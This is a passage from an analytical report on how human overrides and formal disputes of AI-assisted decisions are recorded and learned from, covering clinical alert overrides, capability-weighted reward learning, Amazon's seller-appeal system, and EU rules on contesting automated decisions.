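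Counting overrides is still a good way to locate a problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one of them, which warns staff that an infected patient is not properly isolated, rose sharply in April 2023. The expert panel was unfamiliar with this alert, and a technical review found no fault in its logic. Interviews provided the explanation. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and bedside nurses at one site, many of them new, thought that monitoring infection control was not their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, and the isolation rules did not need to change.

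### Sorting overrides by cause

Singh and colleagues propose inferring such causes statistically and updating a different part of the system for each. Their paper sets out the method but reports no validation, which they say is underway, so only their arguments support it so far. They work for a company called Altitude and developed the method through operational work on a live clinical deployment, which gives them first-hand knowledge of the practical problems but also a stake in the approach.

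Their running example is a patient with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes a hospital stay less likely. An AI system recommends it to a primary care clinician, who refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The system stores the exchange as

I = (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o)

where

- s is the patient's condition, as far as the system has data on it
- r is the recommendation
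- δ is the response: accept, modify or reject
- a is the action the clinician took
- k identifies the clinician
- c is the payment contract
- o is the patient's outcome, which the system adds weeks or months later.

The record includes the contract because it can change which action a clinician prefers. A clinic paid per visit gains from a referral, while one paid for good results has a reason to start the drug at once. The record also includes what happened to the patient but, unlike a dispute record, has no grounds or ruling.

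Rejections and acceptances provide different amounts of information. When a clinician rejects a recommendation, the system gets a preference pair that ranks her own action above the recommended one, as long as it has a record of what she did instead. Her action may be one the system would never have suggested. An acceptance shows only that she preferred the recommendation to whatever she would have done by default, and it is weak evidence even of that if she accepts 95% of recommendations.

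Singh and colleagues consider a modification the most informative kind of override. If a clinician halves the recommended dose, the system learns that the drug was right, that the recommendation was close and that the dose should go down. This works less well for choices such as whether to refer a patient, where a change has no obvious size or direction. The robotics results are also a reason not to treat the modified version as ideal.

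The paper then distinguishes five causes of an override:

| Cause | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician has information that the system lacks | The patient has told her that he is not taking his medication | The data the system uses about patients |
| Judgment: both have the same information, and the clinician disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The reward model |
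| Workflow: the clinician agrees but cannot act now | The visit is too short to explain the drug | Nothing; developers leave the record out |
| Protocol: a local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The data the system uses about the organisation |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's capability; the system may also offer support |

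The distinctions are useful because misreading the reason for an override leads to the wrong fix. If a clinician rejects a drug recommendation because the clinic requires a cardiologist's approval, retraining the reward model to penalize that drug would make the advice worse at clinics without that rule.

However, the causes in the last two rows of the table can produce identical records, in which a clinician rejects the drug and refers the patient. To tell them apart, the paper proposes a classifier that estimates the probability of each cause from the clinician's past overrides, the alternative she chose, her colleagues' responses to similar recommendations and, where the software asks for them, her stated reasons. The classifier depends on the reward model and the capability estimates, which both depend on the classifier, and the paper states that the three have not been shown to settle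 on a stable answer.

The list also has no category for malfunctions. The Allegheny workers had correct data where the tool had zeros. The closest category is "context", which would suggest collecting more data, but the county needed to repair a database query. The claims handler and her insurer's model had the same letter, so her override would count as "judgment". Engineers would then adjust which decisions the model favors, even though the error was a wrong date.

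### Fifty clinicians and one drug

To weight the overrides, Singh and colleagues adapt Bradley and Terry's formula for training reward models. They multiply the difference between the two scores by a factor β that rises with the clinician's capability:

P(a' preferred to r) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(R(a') - R(r))))

β = β_0 + β_1 × κ

Here R is the reward model's score, a' is the clinician's alternative, and β_0 and β_1 are positive constants. Each clinician has a capability, κ, between 0 and 1 in each area of medicine, and it can change over time. If one option is better by 1.5 points, a clinician with a β of 1 chooses it about 82% of the time, and a clinician with a β of 0.3 chooses it about 61% of the time. The second clinician's choices are weaker evidence of which option is better, so they should count for less in training.

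*The Expertise Problem* (2022) had already let β vary with expertise. It gave each human teacher a β that depends on the question, and defined expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's own preferences. Singh and colleagues overlook this work when they say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to separate competence from preference in reward learning. Their more distinctive contribution is to apply the idea to overrides, where a clinician may reject advice she believes is right because she does not trust herself to carry it out.

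Suppose 50 clinicians receive a correct recommendation to start the drug. Fifteen accept it, and the other 35 refer their patients because they lack the skill to start it. Because 70% chose referral, an unweighted model learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. The paper calls this *suppression bias*, the loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out.

Some illustrative numbers show how the weights help. Let β_0 be 0.1 and β_1 be 1, and let κ be 0.2 for the 35 clinicians and 0.9 for the 15. Each override then has a weight of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and each acceptance a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. In a simple weighted vote,

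override share = (35 × 0.3)/(35 × 0.3 + 15 × 1.0) = 10.5/25.5 ≈ 41%

and the drug wins. The method in the paper may discount the 35 even more. Its training objective multiplies each record by β, and the probability formula already contains β. If developers apply both, the pull of each record when the two options have equal scores is proportional to β squared. The weights become 0.09 and 1.0, and the override share falls to about 17%.

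### How the method decides who is capable

The vote came out right because the example supplied the correct values of κ. In practice the method has to estimate them, and it does so by alternating between two steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed and measure how well it predicts each clinician's choices. Clinicians whose choices it predicts well get a high κ.
2. Keep the values of κ fixed and retrain the reward model on the weighted records.

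Capability therefore partly measures agreement with the current reward model. Suppose developers train the first reward model on the 50 clinicians' choices with equal weights. It scores referral higher because most of them chose it, so it predicts the 35 well and the 15 badly. The values of κ are then reversed, at 0.9 for the 35 and 0.2 for the 15. The override share becomes 35/(35 + 15 × 0.3), or about 89%, and the next round starts from an even more lopsided vote.

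A better start can prevent this. The paper proposes starting with guideline-based recommendations and setting κ provisionally from credentials, experience and specialty. If the first reward model favours the drug, the same two steps give the 15 clinicians the higher capability. That result comes from the guidelines and credentials, not from the overrides.

The clinicians' choices favour the wrong answer. Because β is always positive, the formula never puts the chance of choosing the worse option above 50%. If the drug is better, each of the 35 overrides therefore has a probability of at most 50%. If referral is better, that limit applies only to the 15 acceptances, so the inverted reward model fits the records more closely. Other decisions by the same clinicians might not help, because κ covers a whole area such as heart failure. A nurse practitioner who manages other heart drugs well would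 get a high κ, and her overrides of this drug would count for more.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a similar method that support this. The method trains a reward model and a trust value for each simulated expert at the same time. Trust values can be negative, so the method can reverse the judgments of an expert who is consistently wrong. With three reliable experts and one consistently wrong one, it learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three consistently wrong ones, it never did. All the experts started with equal trust, so the majority set the initial direction, and the method reversed the judgments of the only expert who was right. Experts who answered at random did much less damage. The 35 clinicians resemble the consistently wrong experts, since they all avoid the same drug.

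*REALM* (2026) is more encouraging about ranking people without known answers. Its method ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen conditions tested. But on a task with only two options, it estimated a reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Someone choosing between a recommendation and one alternative also has only two options.

The same weakness affects individuals. Until the reward model has learned that potassium matters, it will mispredict the experienced doctor who rejects the drug because of a patient's potassium level, and this lowers her κ. The classifier may discount her again, because it treats a rejection as more likely to reflect low capability if most highly rated colleagues accept the same advice. A clinician who accepts nearly everything, however, is easy to predict for any reward model that agrees with the system's recommendations. Singh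 and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and expect patient outcomes to expose such clinicians eventually.

Their example also assumes that less experienced staff override more, with imagined rates of 15% among experienced doctors and 80% among early-career nurse practitioners. Real alerts do not always follow this pattern. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Rheumatology overrode 57% of these alerts, and emergency care overrode 4%. Rheumatologists prescribe these drugs routinely. Much of the difference may come from their patients, because the override rate was 60% for people who had taken such drugs before and about 4% for everyone else. Either way, it would be a mistake to read rheumatology's high rate as a lack of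 skill.

### Checking against patients' outcomes

Singh and colleagues recognise that their method is circular and could settle on the clinicians' shared bias. They therefore keep patients' outcomes out of the training loop and use them as a separate test. Developers set some records aside and check whether the actions the reward model prefers are associated with worse outcomes. If they are, the developers discard the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is capable. In the heart failure example, referred patients would wait longer for the drug. If the delay put more of them in hospital, the test could expose the inverted model.

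This is an advantage over ordinary preference data, where nobody later finds out which of two answers was better. But developers need to know what caused the outcome. Clinicians may refer their sickest patients, who would have done worse with any treatment. The paper says developers need causal inference methods to correct for this and names several, but does not work out how to apply them. No one can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other option. Some outcomes are also missing because patients change insurers, get treatment elsewhere or decline slowly in ways that medical records do not capture.

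The test is also coarse because it accepts or rejects a whole reward model. A model that is right about most patients could pass even if it discounts a doctor who has noticed a danger to a few. If the clinicians with the highest κ share a bad habit, the weighting strengthens it. The paper calls this *amplification bias* and recommends comparing the model with guidelines and with other sites.

The most troublesome failure described in the paper is the *no-self-correction problem*. For example, an organisation may have taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referral recommendations, and the reward model learns to rank referrals lower. The system then recommends fewer referrals, leaving fewer to override or accept. A small group of patients who need a cardiologist get worse, but their records contain no rejected referral, and the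 decline looks like the ordinary course of the disease. The system appears to be working by all the usual indicators, since override rates are low, the reward model is consistent with the clinicians' choices, and the capability estimates are stable.

The Allegheny hotline had some protection against this, because every call reached a worker whatever its score, and workers could investigate calls the tool had ranked low. A clinician can also refer a patient without a recommendation, but she then has no output to override. The paper therefore suggests showing clinicians some of the recommendations the reward model ranks low, auditing the system against guidelines, and monitoring which recommendations it has stopped making.

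## What a documented dispute adds

Singh and colleagues have to estimate which of five causes led to each override because clinicians seldom state the cause. A dispute record includes the overseer's own reasons and whether they were upheld.

### One record, field by field

The claims handler's dispute about the asthma claim might leave the record below. The last column shows what the insurer would have stored if she had only changed "refuse" to "pay".

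| Field | Dispute record | Override log |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The full assessment, ending in "refuse" | The same |
| Disputed claim | "The customer had steroid treatment in the twelve months before purchase" | Nothing |
| Grounds | The model took the date of the letter for the date of the treatment | Nothing |
| Evidence | The letter's paragraph about a hospital stay; the clause on exclusions | Nothing |
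| Checks made | The specialist obtained the surgery's records, which date the steroids to three years before purchase and show no later asthma treatment | Nothing |
| Ruling | Challenge upheld; pay the claim | "Pay" |
| Reasons | "The steroids were given three years before purchase. The exclusion does not apply." | Nothing |
| Policy version | Travel policy, January 2026 wording | Nothing |
| Model version | Claims model 3.1, instructions of 2 March 2026 | Nothing |
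| People and dates | Handler, 9 June; team leader, 10 June; specialist, 16 June | Handler, 9 June |

A documented dispute identifies the claim being challenged, which is much narrower than the whole output. An assessment may contain twenty statements, and engineers who know that only a date was wrong can correct the date and leave the rest alone.

The two versions help the insurer decide whether it can still use the ruling. If the insurer shortens the exclusion from twelve months to six, old rulings about treatment eight months before purchase will no longer be correct. The asthma ruling will remain correct because three years is outside both periods. Engineers can use the model version to identify which model made the mistake and check whether a newer one still makes it.

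Challenges that fail are worth recording too. They give the insurer examples of correct refusals that looked wrong to an experienced handler.

The checks show that the specialist relied on records the model didn't have. If engineers train the model to answer "pay" from the letter alone, it may learn to favour the customer whenever a letter is unclear. A better answer to an unclear letter would have been a request for the records.

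### How Amazon uses reversed decisions

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for appeals from sellers whom Amazon has blocked for suspected violations. Li and Huang work at Amazon. A first reviewer, the Maker, screens each appeal. If the Maker rejects it, a second reviewer, the Checker, examines the case again and may reinstate the seller. The system reads the file and the Maker's rejection and predicts the Checker's ruling. It learns from disputes over human decisions, but an insurer could keep the same kind of record when a specialist reviews a model's refusal.

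Checkers often reverse a rejection because of an extra check, such as consulting a supplier database or comparing transaction logs. A language model given only the Maker's file and the final outcome has to guess what the check revealed. It may state that a supplier's documents appear authentic when nothing in the file could establish this. In the 27 appeals that the researchers analysed as test data, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative actions, and the others 2.0. This difference supports the idea that extra checks lead to reversals, though Checkers may also document their work more fully when they reverse a colleague.

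To separate missing facts from bad reasoning, the system turns every past case into a graph with four layers:

- *evidence*, such as an invoice, with a reference to its source
- *actions*, the checks a reviewer made, such as looking up the supplier in a registry
- *factors*, what the result of a check means for the decision, such as "supplier relationship confirmed"
- *decisions*, to reinstate the seller or reject the appeal

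The Maker and the Checker each have their own chain from evidence to decision. Where the Checker reverses the Maker, a *conflict edge* links the Maker's mistaken factor to the Checker's factor that replaced it. The researchers link factors because two people can make the same check and interpret it differently. One reviewer might accept an ambiguous registry match as reasonable confirmation, while another might consider it insufficient proof.

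A language model extracts the graphs from the reviewers' written records. It may include only actions that a reviewer documented, and must tie each one to evidence. Ordinary software then checks the graphs' structure, for instance that every factor is supported by an action, and sends faulty parts back to the model. These checks can find a missing link, but they cannot show whether a reviewer performed a documented action.

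When a new appeal arrives, the system works through these steps:

1. It builds a graph of the Maker's reasons for the rejection.
2. It retrieves the 20 most similar past cases, which a language model narrows to five.
3. It matches the Maker's reasons to reasons in those cases and looks up how Checkers dealt with them.
4. It adapts the Checkers' actions to the new case, for example by substituting the new supplier's name.
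5. It searches the file for evidence that would complete each action.
6. It recommends reinstatement, rejection or a *request for more information*.

When the file has no evidence for an action the system treats as critical, the system requests the specific item that is missing, such as the supplier's registration certificate. If a less important action is missing, the case for reinstatement is weaker, but reinstatement is still possible. Many systems give no answer when a model's confidence is low, which leaves the reviewer without a next step. At the travel insurer, earlier disputes about doctors' letters could lead a system like this to request the surgery's records.

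The underlying language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, is not trained further, and the system changes only through its library of past cases. A company that changes its policy can therefore remove outdated cases much more easily than it could from a trained model. But without the library, the model would make its old mistakes again.

One appeal in the paper shows why a record should include every stage. A customer received food that had expired three months earlier. An Amazon warehouse had shipped it, so it was unclear whether the warehouse or the seller was responsible. The first reviewer rejected the appeal under a zero-tolerance policy on food safety. The seller then sent purchase orders and stock records, and a review of the inventory led to a provisional reversal. An outside inspection of the warehouse also supported the seller. The final reviewer contacted the supplier and found one defect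 against 4,523 compliant transactions, and Amazon approved the appeal after 107 days. A log of only the complaint and the outcome would show that Amazon reinstated a seller of expired food, and a model trained on it might learn that expired food is a minor matter.

### How much 24 cases can show

Du and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions by measuring how often each agreed with the Checker. They report percentages without case counts, so the table adds the counts that would match those percentages in a test set of 27 appeals.

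| Version | Agreement | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
| Language model that can request information | 87.5% | 21 of 24 |
| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 |
| Majority vote of similar past cases | 37.0% | 10 of 27 |
| Language model with past cases as plain text | 63.0% | 17 of 27 |
| The same, able to request information | 66.7% | 18 of 27 |

The paper concludes that giving the language model past cases as plain text made it worse, because agreement fell from 70.8% to 63.0%. But 17 correct answers would give 70.8% on 24 appeals and 63.0% on 27, so the whole drop could come from scoring the two versions on different numbers of appeals.

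The full system appears to have got six more appeals right than the language model alone. If it also got right every appeal that the language model did, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, as often as six coin tosses all land the same way. The evidence is weaker if it got some of those appeals wrong. Its lead over the version that could only request information is two appeals, which could easily be luck. The test therefore gives some support to the system as a whole, but cannot show that the graphs and past cases add anything to requesting information. Even if 23 of 24 is the right count, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 80% to 99%.

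The language model's agreement with the checkers was also low to begin with. Checkers had overturned 19 of the 27 rejections, so a rule that reinstated every seller would have matched their decisions 70.4% of the time, about as often as the model did.

The scoring also counts a request as agreement if the Checker relied on actions that the file could not support, even if the Checker then reached a decision. Some of the rise from 70.8% to 87.5% may therefore come from appeals on which the system no longer had to predict the ruling, though it makes sense to reward a system for not guessing.

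The system has been running on live appeals since 17 January 2026. The paper's abstract reports that the system agreed with Checkers in 96.3% of cases, which fits 131 of the first 136, but a table in the paper gives 132 of 136, or 97.1%. According to the table, Checkers reinstated all 47 sellers the system recommended reinstating. That is encouraging, though 47 successes in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

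Readers can also work out the four disagreements from the table's figures. In three of them, the system requested information on an appeal that the Checker rejected. In the fourth, it recommended rejecting a seller whom the Checker reinstated. Du and colleagues say the disagreements were not failures of reasoning, because Checkers had used internal tools that the system lacked, such as physical checks of warehouse bins. This is a good defence of the three requests, but in the fourth case the system should have asked for information instead of wrongly recommending rejection.

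All these figures take the Checker's ruling as correct, so if Checkers share a mistaken habit, a system that copies it scores well.

### What people write when software asks why

Amazon's system needs reviewers who write down what they checked. Hospitals have asked doctors to explain overrides for years, and the results are often poor.

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) uses data from ten US healthcare organisations, where staff overrode 91% of 3.1 million drug interaction alerts. They picked a reason from a list for 71% of the overrides. The lists had between 3 and 100 options, and many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert. Of the 177 options across all sites, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions, including "Patient is NOT pregnant". Staff chose an irrelevant reason 84,911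 times, about 4% of the overrides with a reason. The true share of careless choices is probably higher, because someone who clicks at random will often hit a plausible option.

Most of the plausible reasons would not count as challenges either. The largest group, about 40%, were promises to monitor the patient or take precautions, and a doctor who makes such a promise may well agree with the alert. "Error in data", which would have given engineers something definite to investigate, accounted for about 0.1%, though only two sites offered it.

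In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose the option for giving no reason in 38% of them, and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Two clinical pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate, so many of these doctors apparently made a sound decision but recorded nothing useful about it.

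Even a sensible reason may be untrue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared the reasons prescribers recorded for overrides with patients' charts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that this happened in only 43 (36%). In 80 other cases, the prescriber had selected "other" and written nothing, but the reviewer found a possible reason in the notes for 70. The study selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so typical prescribers may monitor patients as promised more often.

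These lists appear after the doctor has decided to override, so the doctor can easily give a reason that played no part in the decision. A reason found afterwards can still help settle a dispute. If the handler doubted the refusal because the traveller seemed honest and only later noticed the paragraph about the hospital stay, that paragraph is still good evidence. The problem is more serious if engineers train a model on the handler's written critique as an example of how an expert reasons.

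### Short comments that found real faults

Free text can be very useful when somebody investigates it. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied 120 alert rules at Partners HealthCare in Boston that each had at least ten staff comments. They compared a sample of the comments with patients' charts and the logic of each rule. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 needed improvement, together more than a quarter of the system's active rules.

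One rule was supposed to warn doctors when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent test. A doctor objected to an alert because the patient's potassium was 4.3, well above the rule's limit of 3.0. The alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After engineers corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another comment, in response to advice to prescribe a beta blocker, read "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software had filed it under a drug class that the rule did not include.

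The researchers also tried to predict which rules had faults. When they ranked rules by how often staff commented on an alert, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random ranking. When they ranked rules by the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. The content of the comments therefore predicted faults much better than their frequency did. The average comment was only 25 characters long, so an overseer may not need to write much, as long as a reviewer can look up the case and test the objection.

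### What documentation costs

Even short comments add up to hours of work. Singh and colleagues expect a clinician to receive about 500 recommendations a week. If she disputed a fifth of them and spent three minutes on each, she would spend five hours a week writing disputes. That doesn't include the time needed to decide them.

Somebody also has to read the disputes. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 override comments in one year at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They had GPT-4 and two physicians summarize the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated GPT-4's summaries more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.7) and equally accurate. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so reading is probably no longer the main obstacle. A summary shows which complaints are common, but someone still has to check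 whether a particular complaint is right.

The effort of giving a reason affects what people do. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that asking clinicians for a brief justification when they override reduces inappropriate prescribing, but also that too many interruptions make them ignore alerts. Doctors in the kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues had to explain an override but could choose "remind me next visit" without giving a reason. They chose this option for 182 of 1,243 alerts (14.6%). Some may have been short of time, but the researchers suspect others were avoiding having to explain an override.

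The effect is more worrying when only disagreement takes effort. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend action in immigration cases. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. The group argues that this encourages officials with a backlog to approve whatever the tool recommends. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Neither point shows how much the requirement changes decisions. An organisation could reduce the imbalance by also asking officials to explain a random sample of acceptances.

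Some people also write far more than others. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians reviewed criteria for judging a medical model's answers, and one of them wrote 275 of the 387 free-text comments (71%). A model trained on those comments would learn mostly from one person's concerns.

Documenting a dispute can also expose private information. Wright and colleagues did not collect free-text reasons because they had found that such entries often contained patients' health information and sometimes passwords. The insurer's dispute record refers to a doctor's letter and the surgery's records, but the insurer's engineers may need only the ruling and the dates of the letter and the treatment. The insurer could keep the medical documents in a separate store that few people can open, and put a reference to them in the record.

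Finally, a written dispute creates evidence about the person who raised it. A manager could count the handler's failed challenges, while a colleague who never challenges the model would have none. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a clinician may also be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while 2 thought such tools could help them document and defend their decisions.

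*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* suggests that the fear is only partly justified. In its experiment, US laypeople judged a fictional physician more favourably for accepting AI advice when it matched standard care. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no significant difference to their judgments. German physicians gave similar judgments, although the AI's recommendation influenced them more. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and records why may therefore have little to fear from a jury. However, interviews and fictional cases cannot measure how many disputes people decide not to raise.

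## Who decides a dispute, and whether the system must change

The specialist who ruled on the asthma claim worked for the insurer and had the authority to change its decision. The insurer's own procedure determined whether anyone then had to change the model. Similarly, people who win a dispute over an automated decision usually get a new decision, but little in the law requires an organisation to fix the system that made the old one.

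### Four levels of review

If the traveller and the insurer cannot agree, a dispute can pass through up to four levels.

| Level | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can order |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the first decider | The original file and anything the person has added | A new decision in the case |
| Internal review | The organisation's other records, including similar cases | A new decision, and a change to the system if managers have given the reviewer that authority |
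| Independent review | What the two sides send | A binding decision or only a recommendation, depending on the law |
| Court | Evidence the court orders the parties to disclose | A binding order, which occasionally extends to the system |

An internal reviewer is the most likely to notice a recurring mistake, but works for the organisation that would have to pay to fix it. An outside reviewer has less reason to protect the system but usually knows less about it. A court can compel disclosure, but few people would sue over something as small as a cancelled trip.

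Organisations can also use the lower levels to delay challenges at the higher ones. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Arkansas, where an algorithm cut many disabled people's hours of home care and some of them sued. The state agency argued that they first had to exhaust its own appeals process, but the courts eventually rejected that argument.

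The traveller could in principle use all four levels. The claims handler could probably go no further than internal review, because the legal right to contest an automated decision belongs to the person subject to it.

### What European law requires

Three European Union laws cover parts of this process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and some other services.

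| Provision | In a single case | For the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output | The design must make this possible and include a way to stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system assigns competent overseers and tells people that it is using AI in decisions about them | The organisation monitors the system and suspends it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
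| AI Act, Article 86 | The person can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing |
| DSA, Article 17 | The platform gives reasons for a restriction and explains how to contest it | Nothing |
| DSA, Article 20 | The platform reviews complaints and reverses decisions that were wrong | Nothing |
| DSA, Article 21 | An independent body reviews the decision, but its ruling does not bind the platform | Nothing |

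None of these provisions requires an organisation to retrain or repair a model because a challenge succeeded. Article 26 comes closest, but it applies when a system presents a risk, and a single misdated doctor's letter would probably not count as one.

*Article 14* best fits the claims handler's job. It lets her override the system's output but gives her no way to raise a dispute, so an insurer could comply fully and still learn nothing from her about doctors' letters.

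### Two disputes over credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is necessary for a contract or rests on the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives them rights that include human intervention. The human reviewer acts for the organisation that made the decision, so the article guarantees an internal review but not an independent one. It also doesn't specify what the reviewer must check.

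Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made the article more useful. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

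The court ruled that calculating the score could itself be the decision, because banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Otherwise, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of an automated decision from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have had the information needed to give one. The ruling also directs challenges to the company that can fix the scoring model, although the court did not give this as a reason.

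The judgment's effect on the travel insurer is less clear. A handler there reads each assessment, and she and the model belong to the same organisation. If she almost always followed the model's recommendation, a traveller could argue that the model was making the decision.

The court also described something close to a duty to maintain the system. National laws that authorise automated decisions must include safeguards, such as appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. These duties apply whether or not anyone complains, and the court did not make a successful challenge evidence of a breach.

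In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that the main purpose of the explanation owed to her was to let her contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation may help her find an error but often cannot prove one.

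A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret, such as its scoring method, must give that part to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then decides how much of it, if any, the challenger may see.

CK's case also shows how little a favourable ruling can achieve. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not explained her score properly. The ruling became final, but the company gave her no further information. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had done enough. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

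Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed amending it, but a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a digital rights group, welcomed the omission.

### When the AI Act applies

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable:

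- From 2 December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. It covers decisions that a human made with the help of AI, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally does not. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how useful the right will be before then. Until Article 26 applies, the Act also does not require organisations to tell people that a high-risk system was involved, so some people who might want an explanation will not know to ask for one.

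These articles probably would not apply to the travel insurer anyway, because Annex III covers the use of AI to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance and does not mention travel claims.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The DSA has produced far more data than the other two laws. It lets users contest a platform's decision to restrict a post or suspend an account, and in many cases its decision to leave up a post they reported. They can complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to court or to a certified independent body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but need not accept their rulings.

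Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (about 30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

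These figures combine decisions by AI with decisions by human moderators, so they do not show how often the AI is wrong. They also cover only decisions that users contested.

The platforms also write most of the rules that reviewers apply. In the first half of 2025, they made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions, and the rest involved content reported as illegal. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, is based in Ireland. According to its *Transparency Report*, it asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. Its rulings do not include general comments on policy, so when the same mistake recurs, it rules on each case separately.

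User groups have begun to look for patterns themselves. digiQ, a Slovak association, submitted disputes about posts attacking Roma, migrants, gay people and religious minorities. Nearly all the posts were in Slovak, and they had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ disputes in which it reviewed the content. Because digiQ chose which posts to submit, this percentage does not measure the filters' accuracy in Slovak, but it is a good reason for engineers to test them.

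### Rulings made without seeing the content

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Appeals Centre made 10,285 rulings. It saw the content in 2,907 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default. Counting these defaults as overturned decisions would raise the rate to 88%.

The figures for defaults in the table below are approximate, and the last follows from the others by subtraction.

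| Subject of the dispute | Rulings after review | Overturned after review | Default rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |
| A post the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

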